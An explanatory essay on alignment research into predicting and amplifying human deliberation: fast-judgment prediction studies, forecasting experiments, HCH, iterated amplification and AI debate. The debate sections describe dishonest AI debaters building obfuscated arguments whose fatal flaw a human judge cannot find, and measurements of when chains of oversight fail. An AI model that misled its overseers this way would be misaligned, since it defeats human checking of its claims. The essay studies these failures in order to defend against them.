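If Dana's final answer is 0.95, predicting 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.0025, predicting 0.5 gives about 0.20, and predicting 0, the correct answer to the question, gives about 0.90.

To imitate a budget spent mostly on fast judgments, the group also removed slow judgments from the training data, which it called masking. Without masking, the algorithms could learn from all the slow judgments outside the test set. With light masking, they had the slow judgment in only 10% of cases, where a case is one person's answers to one question. With heavy masking, they had the slow judgment in 3% of cases, only the fast and medium judgments in another 7%, and only the fast judgment in the remaining 90%.

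The algorithms used other people's answers in different ways. Two standard kinds of collaborative filtering treated each person at each time limit as a separate user, so Dana after 15 seconds and Dana after four minutes counted as two users. Nearest neighbours looks for users or questions with similar answers. Singular value decomposition describes every user and every question by a few numbers and combines them to predict an answer. Two neural networks learned similar descriptions but predicted how each person's answers would change over time, and one of them allowed only changes in a straight line. A hierarchical regression pooled everybody's answers to a question and estimated how they tended to move between the fast judgment and the slow one. It did not use information about who was answering or what the question said.

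For comparison, the group included a rule that always predicted 50% and two "clairvoyant" predictors with access to the correct answers. One predicted that everyone would state the truth with full confidence. The other predicted the usual answer people give to a true statement or to a false one (the base rate).

| Method (no masking) | Politifact error | Fermi error |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
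| Truth, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Base rate given the truth | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Neural network, straight-line change | 0.131 | 0.137 |

Always predicting 50% requires no information, so an algorithm has learned something useful only if it does better than that. The hierarchical regression cut the error by 29% on Fermi questions and by 10% on Politifact. The neural networks barely improved on 50% for Fermi questions, though the group had expected them to do well.

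In these data, a machine that always reported the correct answer as the person's conclusion would have been a much worse predictor than one that always predicted 50%. A participant who gives a true statement a probability of 0.65 is leaning towards the correct answer, but a prediction of 1 has an error of 0.12, while a prediction of 0.5 has an error of only 0.02. Predicting the truth produces far larger errors for people who are confidently wrong, like Dana.

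Knowing the truth did help once the predictor allowed for people's uncertainty. The errors in the table are roughly what you would expect if people gave true statements an average probability of about two thirds and false ones about one third. Predicting those averages gave the lowest error on Politifact. Evans and colleagues conclude that a language model that could work out the correct answers could improve the predictions. The language models they tried in 2018 learned little from so few questions, but today's are far better at working out answers.

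On the Fermi questions, however, the regression beat even the base rate given the truth. Other people's answers were more informative there than the correct answer, presumably because they also reflect which questions mislead people. If most participants forget to multiply, their answers to the Moscow question will be high, and the prediction for the next participant should be high too.

The masking results are the study's best evidence for relying on fast judgments. Under heavy masking, the regression's Fermi error rose from 0.098 to 0.114, so it kept 60% of its advantage over always predicting 50%. On Politifact, the error rose from 0.123 to 0.127, and the regression kept about 70% of that advantage. If everyone used all the time allowed, the heavily masked Fermi data would take an average of 26 seconds per case to collect, about a tenth of the 255 seconds for the full data.

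### What was wrong with the data

That result looks less impressive because of a flaw that Evans and colleagues found in their own data. The slow judgments were more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the group had hoped. People often started at 50% and became more confident with time, while those who were confident at first tended to stay where they were. It is easy to substitute fast judgments for slow ones when the two are so similar. The results don't show whether fast judgments would be as useful for predicting conclusions that take days to reach and often overturn the first impression.

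The study also provides little evidence about predicting a particular person. The group randomly divided each participant's answers into two halves, ranked people by their accuracy on one half, and checked whether the ranking held on the other. They could not rule out that the best two thirds of participants were all equally skilled. With so few answers from each person, the algorithms could not distinguish real differences between people from luck. The regression did best while treating everyone as interchangeable, so its prediction for Dana did not depend on Dana being the one who answered.

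The training data usually lacked the participant's own first answer as well. To keep the test separate from the training data, the group removed a participant's medium judgment on every question where it tested the slow one, and removed the fast judgment 80% of the time. So the errors in the table mostly reflect what an algorithm can learn from other people's answers to a question. They are much weaker evidence of how well Alice's guess after 15 seconds predicts her answer after four minutes.

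Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms to learn to tell from the wording whether a question would be hard. They needed other people to have answered the question already, and would have had no basis for predicting anything about a new one. An alignment proposal would need predictions about new questions, because an AI system will keep facing decisions that nobody has thought about before.

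Finally, each answer carried little information, because participants chose from 20 probabilities and were nearly certain on easy questions and close to 50% on hard ones. The study also did not measure a noise ceiling, the best accuracy any predictor could reach given that the same person may answer differently on another occasion. Measuring it would have required people to answer the same questions again later, from scratch. Without it, nobody can tell whether an error of 0.098 is close to the best possible.

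For these reasons, Evans and colleagues say that their data have "serious limitations" and are unlikely to be a good testing ground. They recommend collecting many more judgments from each person, on longer tasks where a little extra work slightly improves the answer. They also recommend questions without a correct answer, where people can differ in what they want as well as in what they know. They tried one such task, asking researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

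### Forecasting Elizabeth Van Nostrand

People can also make these predictions. Elizabeth Van Nostrand is an independent researcher who checks claims from books to decide whether the books are worth her time. In 2019 she worked with Parallel Forecast and Foretold, an online prediction platform, on experiments in which other people forecast the results of her checks. She announced the results of the largest experiment in *Forecasting Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019), a post on her blog, Aceso Under Glass.

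The experiment used ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate, or prior. She gave it as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number, to show how unsure she was about what she would conclude after further research.

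Forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would say about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes. They were paid for accuracy and didn't know which claims she would check, so they had reason to take every claim seriously. She picked eight of the ten at random and spent six hours on them in total.

The organisers recruited 19 forecasters through their own network, mostly from the effective altruism movement and forecasting platforms. They later added a comparison group of crowdworkers. They averaged each group's forecasts and scored them with a logarithmic rule. A forecast scores better the more probability it gave to what happened, and the best possible score is 0.

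The network forecasters averaged about −0.5, which the organisers compare to giving 70% to an event that then happens. The crowdworkers and Van Nostrand's own priors both scored about −4, which is like giving about 5% to an event that then happens. On average, then, the network forecasters predicted her conclusions far better than she had after three minutes of thought.

The logarithmic rule may exaggerate the difference, because it penalises overconfidence severely. Suppose Van Nostrand first expects to end up between 80% and 90% and then ends up at 70%. Her guess was fairly close, but it scores terribly because it gave almost no probability to 70%. A forecaster can score much better just by spreading the same guess more widely. The organisers suspected that this accounted for much of the improvement, most of which came from the first two forecasts on each claim. They also found that mixing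 the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them further.

It would be unfair to conclude much from the crowdworkers' low score. Nobody told them that the judgment they were predicting was Van Nostrand's, and they spent less effort than the network group. They also never used the more complicated forecast shapes that could have protected them from large losses.

The organisers estimated that a forecast by the network group cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, and that money spent on the forecasters yielded about 73% as much information as the same amount spent on her. If so, the forecasters supplied about 88% as much information as her own research did (0.73 × 1.2 ≈ 0.88).

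Forecasting could save Van Nostrand time. Because she checks a random selection of claims, the organisers could ask for forecasts on 100 claims and have her research only eight. They would have to raise the rewards in proportion, since each forecast would be less likely to count. A fast model trained on her finished answers could in principle replace the forecasters, which would be a form of distillation.

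The forecasts could have influenced the conclusions they were meant to predict. Before doing her research, Van Nostrand read the forecasters' comments, from which the organisers had removed probabilities and overall opinions. One forecaster had written that the claim about Britain's legal climate seemed more likely true than not, because the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had limited the monarchy and strengthened merchants. Van Nostrand saw only the reasons, but people given the same evidence often reach the same verdict. She changed none of her answers when she saw the full forecasts after her research, though the comments could already have influenced her by then.

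Forecasters from her own circles may also have shared her biases. If they and she both tended to distrust conventional history, for example, their answers would match hers more often than their knowledge of her reasoning could explain. Sharing her biases would help them predict her conclusions, but that advantage would disappear if they had to predict someone from a different background.

The organisers called the project an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment because they made several decisions along the way. In two earlier rounds, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions poorly. A sample of eight claims and one researcher is enough to show that such predictions sometimes succeed, but too small to show how often.

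To check her own consistency, Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. The organisers found her answers highly consistent. This makes it less likely that the forecasters were predicting her mood on one afternoon, though someone rereading her own notes will probably agree with herself more than someone starting afresh.

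### Rohin Shah's forecast and Buck's

In July 2020, Ought ran a contest to predict how Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, would change his mind. Shah was forecasting when most top researchers in artificial general intelligence would both understand the main safety concerns and agree that nobody should build superintelligent systems before solving them. He spent about half an hour on a first forecast and published it with his reasons. Contestants had until the end of the month to predict the forecast he would make after another two to five hours of work, and they could post arguments for him to read. Ought offered $200 for the most accurate prediction and $200 for a comment that changed his thinking.

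The method was meant to save Shah time. If it worked, he would think through only one question in ten properly. For the other nine, he would skim the main arguments and adopt the predicted forecast as his own.

Shah's second forecast was close to his first. He raised the probability that most of these researchers already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability that they would agree after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%.

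Ethan Perez, who won the prize for accuracy, later explained that he had divided Shah's first forecast into periods and adjusted each by a rough factor. He multiplied the probability for 2020 to 2022 by four, raised the probabilities for the next two periods by 20% and 15%, lowered those from 2041 onwards by 10%, and rescaled the total to 100%. He assumed that Shah wouldn't change his mind much, and judged the size of each change from how many comments argued for it and how many votes those comments had. For example, several popular comments said that Shah's probability for the next two years was too low.

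Perez's account is a rare case of a forecaster describing something close to pure direct prediction. He started from a fast judgment and adjusted it using a simple measure of the arguments Shah was about to read, without having to work out how Shah would weigh them.

The method also predicted one change in the wrong direction. Perez lowered the probability that agreement would come after 2100 or never, but Shah raised it. According to Ought, the other contestants had lowered it even more than Perez did. Counting arguments and votes will miss a change like this if the person makes it for reasons of their own.

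Shah's replies to comments show another weakness of counting. He wrote that he had already thought of most of the considerations people raised, and that it wasn't obvious how hearing them again should change his forecast. One consideration new to him was that younger researchers seemed more likely to take safety concerns seriously. It helps to know whether Shah has already taken an argument into account when predicting its effect on him, and you can't tell that from the number of votes.

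In a similar question that summer, Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020), people on the forecasting site predicted what "Buck's informed prediction" would be of the computing power used in the largest machine learning training run before 2030. The question was open from 30 June to 8 July, and 23 people took part. Their median was 12.3 on the question's scale, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 9.0 to 16.4. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous, so the forecasts could not be scored against an official answer.

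### What the forecasters may have been doing

Van Nostrand's forecasters could have made good predictions in several ways. Someone predicting her view of Britain's legal climate might have researched the subject and assumed that she would find the same things. That would be predicting the truth, and it would work because she is a competent researcher. Someone who had read her blog might have simulated her research in their head, imagining her looking for sources and asking which ones would convince her. Another might have noticed that people seldom end up as certain as they expect and widened her first estimate, which is the only one of these methods that is plainly direct prediction.

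The detailed comments suggest that at least some forecasters did their own research. If so, they went through steps a little like Van Nostrand's, though they may not have meant to imitate her. This fits Jane Heal's view that predicting what people will think about a subject generally means thinking about the subject oneself.

Knowing the subject would not always have been enough to predict Van Nostrand's conclusion. In an earlier round, on a book about the fall of Rome, one claim was that nobody built merchant ships larger than the Roman ones until the 15th century. She thought this was true of the Mediterranean, but she also checked Chinese ships and gave the claim a probability of 10% at most. A historian who assumed that the claim was only about Europe could have known all about Roman ships and still mispredicted her answer. Knowing how literally she reads a sentence would have helped,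 and the historian could have judged that by imagining her reading this one or by remembering how she had treated earlier claims.

The forecasters could also combine methods. They could see Van Nostrand's first estimate and the group's current average, and the software let them copy the average and adjust it slightly. A forecaster might have copied the average, widened it a little and then moved it after reading about English law. Neither the score nor the finished forecast would show how much each step had contributed. The same uncertainty applies to other successful predictions of human judgment, such as experts' forecasts of court rulings and language models' predictions of people's choices.

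Goldberg's formulas and the hierarchical regression of Evans and colleagues are clearer cases of direct prediction, because anyone can check that they contain no steps of reasoning. But the formulas predicted ratings of questionnaire scores, and the regression predicted answers that took minutes. The forecasts about Van Nostrand and Shah concerned longer deliberation, but people made them largely in their heads, so most of the method can't be inspected.

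An experiment could test the methods separately by controlling what forecasters see. One group would see the new claim but not Van Nostrand's first estimate. Another would see her first estimate and her record on earlier claims, but no description of the new claim, so they couldn't research the subject or imagine her researching it. Van Nostrand would also have to work without seeing anyone's comments. If the second group predicted her conclusion nearly as well as the first, that would be good evidence that a conclusion reached after an hour's research can be predicted without following the research.

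## The case for building long deliberation out of short judgments

Direct prediction needs finished conclusions to learn from, and nobody has a collection of conclusions that took someone ten years to reach. Amplification needs only short judgments, which a person can make in an hour or less, and its depth comes from how it combines them.

### Consulting copies of oneself

Christiano described the idealised version, HCH, in 2016. Dana has an hour to answer a question, and a machine she can ask other questions. The machine answers each one exactly as Dana would if she had an hour and the same machine. In effect, she is consulting an endless tree of copies of herself. Christiano knew of no better way to say precisely what a person's enlightened judgment is, though he thought this definition had plenty of problems.

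To put a price on such a tree, we have to cut it off somewhere. Suppose everyone spends an hour and asks ten questions, except for the people four levels below the top, who ask none. The tree then contains

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111

people and takes 11,111 person-hours, about five and a half years of full-time work. One more level would bring it to 111,111 hours, or 55 years. Nobody in the tree thinks for longer than an hour.

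The time until the answer arrives depends on the questions. If everyone can write all ten at the start, each level works at the same time and the whole thing takes about five hours. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, the copies have to take turns, and Dana waits 11,111 hours. (How much of a long piece of reasoning has to happen in sequence is a separate problem.)

On the Moscow question, Dana might start by asking a copy how many people live in Moscow. The copy says 12.5 million. She asks another for the smaller angle between the hands of a clock at 1:45. That copy asks two questions of her own, about where the minute hand points and how far the hour hand has moved past the 1, and reports 142.5 degrees. Dana then asks another copy to multiply 12.5 million by 142.5. This copy never sees the figure of 15,000,000, so she can't be tempted to compare it with the population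 of a city. She can still drop the "million" from 12.5 million, but Dana can ask someone else to check the units.

Dana could also split the problem more neatly by asking how many inhabitants a city needs for the product to reach 15,000,000. The answer is 15,000,000 / 142.5, or about 105,000. Dana then only has to decide whether Moscow has more than 105,000 inhabitants, which takes a second. A good split can turn a slow judgment into a fast one, but Dana has to understand the problem fairly well to think of it.

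### Training a model to replace the copies

Dana has no copies, and hiring 11,111 people for every question would be impractical. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) replaces the copies with a model that learns from the person it is helping. With ten sub-questions, this method, called iterated amplification, works as follows.

1. Dana takes a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help. The model answers it. She does this ten times and then answers the original question herself. At first the model's replies are random, so she gets nowhere on questions she couldn't have answered alone.
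2. Training teaches the model to give Dana's final answers in one pass. This is distillation.
3. Dana takes another batch of questions. The model can now handle simple sub-questions, so she can answer slightly harder questions than before.
4. The model learns from the new answers, and the process repeats.

Each answer takes an hour of Dana's time and ten calls to the model in every round. If the model learned perfectly, the first round would give the answers of Dana alone, the second those of an 11-person tree, and the fifth those of an 11,111-person tree. With 1,000 questions per round, five rounds would take 5,000 hours of her time, compared with 11 million hours for 1,000 full trees.

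Christiano and colleagues save more time by training a second model to imitate how Dana chooses sub-questions and combines the replies. This model then produces most of the training answers. Dana still has to supply new examples, because the replies she reacts to change as the first model improves.

Ought points out that the early rounds of distillation resemble the task of predicting slow judgments from data. Distillation is a form of direct prediction, and amplification gives it examples to learn from. Nobody has to reflect for more than an hour at a time to produce these examples, which is an advantage over training on finished deliberations. The Van Nostrand experiment's organisers also linked their forecasts to amplification.

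### How the result differs from Dana's own thinking

A simulation is meant to reproduce Dana's thinking. In amplification, each step is something Dana might do in an hour, but the steps together need not resemble anyone's long deliberation. If she were deciding whether to move to another city, the real Dana would go back and forth for weeks, sleep on it and ring her sister. In amplification, one copy of her spends an hour on rents, another spends an hour on how often people keep in touch with old friends after a move, and the Dana at the top of the tree reads ten short replies.

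The trained model may work even less like her. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training and expect the model will generally not follow its structure. It may learn to handle a problem as a whole, which they consider a strength because solving a problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient.

So amplification is a poor way to predict what Dana will actually say. It is meant to estimate what she would say under better conditions, defined as a great many fresh hours with the work divided among them. Dana might not agree that those conditions are better.

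On questions of preference, the person's values matter mainly when she combines the answers to sub-questions. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Sub-questions can cover costs, waiting times and disruption during construction, but someone has to decide how much disruption a shorter wait is worth. The model is supposed to learn these value judgments along with everything else.

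A real week of thought might also change what Dana wants. Every copy in the tree starts as the Dana of today and has only an hour, so the tree's answer will probably stay closer to her present outlook. The tree is therefore the better guide if the week would only have worn her down, but it may miss a legitimate change of mind.

### Experiments on splitting problems

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five kinds of puzzle. One is like following a card through repeated shuffles. The model is given where a fixed shuffle sends each of 64 cards, and has to compute where a given card ends up after, for example, 40 shuffles. To split this question, you ask where the card is after 20 shuffles, and then where a card in that position goes after another 20. Each half splits again until only single shuffles are left, which can be looked up. Others involved finding the shortest route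 through a network or working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.

The model trained by amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computing per question. Learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle. This supports the claim that learning to divide a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it.

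But a hand-written program split up the puzzles, and such a program is easy to write for puzzles of that kind. Christiano and colleagues say that their results provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real-world problems.

Ought (2020) tried something closer to that in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of sub-claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. An argument passed only if all its steps did.

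Without any argument, the judges guessed right on 20 of 51 claims, no better than chance. With two-level arguments, averaging about four steps, they accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. That is an accuracy of 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. However, Ought chose the pass mark and the rule for combining judges' estimates after seeing the results. Two other settings it reports gave 59% and 55%. Judges who evaluated the same step disagreed so much that small changes to the rule changed the outcome.

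The mistakes are more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film is about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. Other details in the review showed that they were older (one was a college graduate), but these were scattered, and no short quotation could convey them. True claims failed for a similar reason. One reviewer spent a paragraph describing a heroine's troubles in a way that made clear the film was good, but no single sentence showed this.

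Ought expected bigger arguments and better rebuttals to help, and they might, since its argument trees were tiny. But the experiment couldn't show whether even two levels were better than one.

Estimation problems seem easier to split. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* describes studies in which Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked groups to estimate quantities that hardly anyone knows. Groups told to break the problem into parts did better than groups told to combine their first guesses, and the method helped groups more than individuals. The Moscow question is an estimation problem, so using it as an example favors amplification.

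Language models can now carry decomposition much further than the systems of 2018 could. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. They used 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model worked out one move, and several calls voted on each move. The run finished without a mistake. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so this is again evidence that a system can carry out a known decomposition, not that it can find one.

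*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines recursive oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The researchers had models play games against each other to estimate how often such a chain would work. For a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, at which the stronger player should take about 91% of the points, the estimated success rate was 52% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three other games. Amplification also passes trust from one model to the next, but the weaker model helps to produce the new answers and doesn't have to catch a stronger opponent lying, so the figures are better read as a warning about long chains of oversight than as a measurement of amplification.

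### Checking one path by debate

Working through a whole tree takes 11,111 hours, but any path from the top to the bottom includes only five people. Debate is meant to get a reliable answer from one such path. In the version proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information.

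Suppose one AI claims that the Moscow product is below 15,000,000 because 12.5 times 142.5 is 1,781. The other accepts the angle and the multiplication and challenges only the units. The judge then only has to decide whether the 12.5 stood for millions. If debaters reliably attack the weakest step, an argument with any bad step will lose, so a debater who wants to win has to avoid bad steps.

Combining short judgments could help even when nobody can write out the whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a case where an AI reaches an answer through a short argument of its own, but the version a person could judge is too long for the AI to produce. The debaters would use the short argument to navigate the long one.

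All this depends on the honest debater finding the bad step. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They call these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes that is extremely hard to factor. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that factors exist, so at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. If the debaters split the range into ten parts, then split each part into ten, and so on for four rounds, they end up with 10,000 ranges. A judge who picks one at random will nearly always pick one that contains no factors.

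An honest argument can look the same. It may have hundreds of steps that all need to be right, while the opponent insists that one is wrong but doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart. An expert can have good reason to be 90% sure of something but be unable to give an argument a layperson could check step by step, because the expert relies on concepts and instincts built up from many cases.

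They expect the problem to limit amplification too. If neither the helpers nor the models trained on them can find the error, combining their answers won't expose it.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover splits that sub-claim in turn, and the process repeats until one is simple enough for a person to judge. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but loses points for naming the wrong direction.

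Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false, nobody can tell which, and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says "too low", it gains 0.1 when the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover can't benefit from an error that it can't find either. If all ten are true and the prover knows it, saying "too low" gains 0.1 every time.

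This works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. Suppose the conclusion needs all ten sub-claims, and all ten are true. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each sub-claim then gets a probability of 0.9, which is off by only 0.1, but the conclusion gets a probability of 0. If the conclusion needs only a majority of the ten, the estimator has to claim that at least five are false to deny it. The sub-claim probabilities are then off by at least 0.5 on average, which is much easier to expose.

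The paper measures this with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. For the argument that needs all ten, ρ is 10. For the one that needs a majority, it is 2. An honest prover can guarantee an average score of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of four, this is 1 in 32 for the majority argument and 1 in 100,000 for the other. A reward that small is easily lost among the estimator's own errors, and making those errors smaller takes more computing.

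The estimator could still need too much computation. For q sub-claims, the paper's bound on that computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 512 for three sub-claims and over a billion for ten. An estimator might need less in practice, but the guarantee is usable only if each claim splits into a few parts.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even true ones. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but this could leave an AI unable to defend many of its correct conclusions. The transit comparison might be stable, since it rests on many separate considerations. A long proof may have no stable version, because one bad step ruins it. The main theorem in the first version also contained an error in how it defined stability, which three of the authors found and fixed.

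Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite earlier experiments, with language models as both debaters and judges, as evidence that debate works in practice. The experiments showed some positive signs on standard sets of questions. But these questions may involve few obfuscated arguments, so success on them is weak evidence that debate works in harder cases.

### Thoughts that may not come apart

Even if everyone in the tree reasons well, some kinds of thinking may not work when divided up. Alex Zhu raises this worry in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, using the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for sudden insights he couldn't explain. A friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan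 answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of any length, and said he knew the form of the answer as soon as he heard the problem.

A tree of ordinary people could solve the original puzzle. Someone would work out that the condition amounts to

x² = n(n + 1)/2,

and 451 helpers could each test one value of n. One of them would find that n = 288 gives x = 204. But nobody testing a single value would be likely to notice the continued fraction.

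The example is a weaker objection if the person in the tree is Ramanujan. His insight took a minute, so it would fit into his hour, and no one in the tree would have to explain it. When HCH is used to predict what a particular person would conclude, it includes any insights that person has within an hour. It may lose insights that come only after months of thinking about a problem, when someone holds many details in mind at once.

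Zhu's objection is stronger against a more ambitious use of HCH, supervising an AI that has insights of its own. HCH would then need to know everything the AI knows. It might have to work out how the AI's insights arise and reproduce them, which could take vastly more effort than the AI spent. One reader replies, under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, that Ramanujan's thinking was probably not so different from that of other great mathematicians, so anyone who could imitate today's best should be able to imitate him. That may be true of Ramanujan, but it does little to answer the objection for an AI.

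John Wentworth (2022), in *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment*, thinks that groups of people are generally bad at solving hard problems by dividing them up, and that HCH would be too. Part of the difficulty is finding a good way to divide the problem, which took most of the insight in the Moscow question. If Dana asks ten questions about rents and salaries when one friendship will decide the matter, even the best possible answers won't help her.

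Christiano and colleagues had argued that human groups face obstacles that copies of a model don't. The copies have no rivalries or careers, and they can work one after another, so the problem doesn't have to split into parts they can do at the same time. The division of labour doesn't have to be efficient either, because the answers ten copies produce together are worth learning from even if they are 10% better than one copy's. Dana can also get help dividing the problem, by using a question to ask "what should I be asking about?"

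The weak point of that reply is that the 10% has to hold in every round, and there may be problems where ten people with an hour each do no better than one. A later version of HCH lets copies talk to each other and write to a shared memory, so understanding can build up over many hours. That makes the tree more like a person thinking for a long time, but a copy who joins late has to read the notes, and an hour of reading may not be enough to understand what the writer understood.

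Yudkowsky's objections in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* concern safety as well as ability. He doesn't see any version of the scheme in which all the parts work at once, and thinks proposed fixes for one difficulty tend to make others worse. In one of his examples, the members of a tree carry out, step by step, a mathematical method that none of them understands. They all mean well, but none of them can tell whether the method serves a good purpose, so the system as a whole isn't necessarily well-meaning. Even if copies of Dana did every step, the system's answer wouldn't be Dana's considered judgment in any useful sense.

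The copies could refuse to take part in anything they don't understand. But Christiano had already noticed that a tree built from a more guarded person is less capable, and a tree limited to what Dana can understand in an hour may be unable to answer the questions people wanted it for. Defenders of amplification also point out that each round adds only a little ability, so there is always a trusted system nearly as capable as the new one. This helps only if the earliest models are trustworthy, and even those would have to be produced by a powerful learning method that could give them aims nobody intended.

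### Mistakes that travel up the tree

Small errors can accumulate from one step to the next in a single simulated chain of thought, and in a tree they can pass upwards from each reply to the answer that uses it. Suppose each person in the tree makes a mistake of their own one time in 1,000, and a single wrong reply is enough to spoil an answer. The top answer is then right only if none of the 11,111 people makes a mistake, and the chance of that is 0.999^11,111, or about 1 in 67,000.

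If an answer instead stays right despite one wrong reply in ten, and goes wrong only with two or more, the error rate levels off. Suppose people at the bottom are wrong with probability 0.001. One level up, the chance that at least two of ten replies are wrong is about 45 × 0.001², which added to the person's own 0.001 chance of error gives a total of about 0.001045. The total then levels off at about 0.00105, however tall the tree is. The same tolerance for error makes an argument stable in a debate. The danger of drift therefore depends less on the size of the tree than on whether people ask overlapping questions and notice when a reply doesn't fit.

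This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when every helper is a copy of Dana. In the earlier example, she loses the millions with probability 0.6 after multiplying. If three copies do the sum and the majority wins, the chance of a wrong result rises to

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

and with more copies it gets closer to 1. Voting worked for the Tower of Hanoi because the models were usually right about each move. Where Dana is usually wrong, she needs a different question, such as one about the units.

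Distillation adds errors of its own. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the model was always less accurate than the combined system it was learning from. That system needed several of the model's answers to be right, so it was slightly less accurate on problems at one level than the model was on problems one level shallower. The losses were small enough that the model still learned the puzzles, and the researchers could measure them because they knew the correct answers.

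Nobody knows whether Dana should move. If the model takes her wish for a safe neighbourhood to mean a quiet one, its replies will steer her answers in the next round, and the next model will learn from those answers. To catch this, someone could ask the real Dana to spend a week on a few of the questions, then compare her answers with the model's. A difference might mean that the model had drifted or that the week had changed her mind.

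## The case for acting under uncertainty about the conclusion

Researchers could check a model's answers against a week of a person's thinking, but not against the century or more that some proposals call for. A system might still act well without ever learning the conclusion if it assigns sensible probabilities to the possible conclusions.

People can know a good deal about a result that nobody will ever compute. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the outcome of a very long deliberation to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which no computer will ever count. The prime number theorem implies that there are about x/ln x primes below a large number x, so the answer is close to 2^(2^100) divided by 8.8 × 10^29. Nobody knows whether the exact number is odd or even, and 50% is a sensible probability for each. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, meaning that the available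 information determines the answer but nobody has done the calculation.

### A goal defined by a deliberation

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to give a four-part mathematical definition of an AI's goal based on a person's reflection.

1. The person. Researchers record a volunteer's brain in detail. H is the mathematical model of that brain that a brute-force search for an explanation of the recordings would find.
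2. The environment. H has access to T, an idealised computer with no limits on memory or speed. A version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory would do.
3. The deliberation. The virtual person thinks for as long as they like. They can make themselves comfortable surroundings, work alongside copies of themselves or emulations of other people, and simulate whole worlds like Earth.
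4. The output. At the end, the person enters a number between 0 and 1. That number is U, and the AI's goal is to make it as high as possible.

The imaginary person in the sealed environment has an unlimited computer, so they can work out what the AI does in the real world and enter a high number only if they approve. This gives the AI a reason to behave in ways they would approve of. The AI's behavior counts as influencing the number only under certain theories of rational choice, such as updateless decision theory, which Christiano had in mind.

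Readers of *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's post presenting the idea on the forum LessWrong, raised many objections to the deliberation. One imagined being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to settle an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer, and said that after ten years the prisoner might well give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with an unlimited computer would start by making the place extremely pleasant. The reader answered that a person who begins by designing an attractive companion may never get back to work.

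Christiano himself raised the subtler problem that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and might start to care more about people in such situations. Another reader added that a person who turned out to have selfish values could tell the AI to serve the simulated people instead of the real ones.

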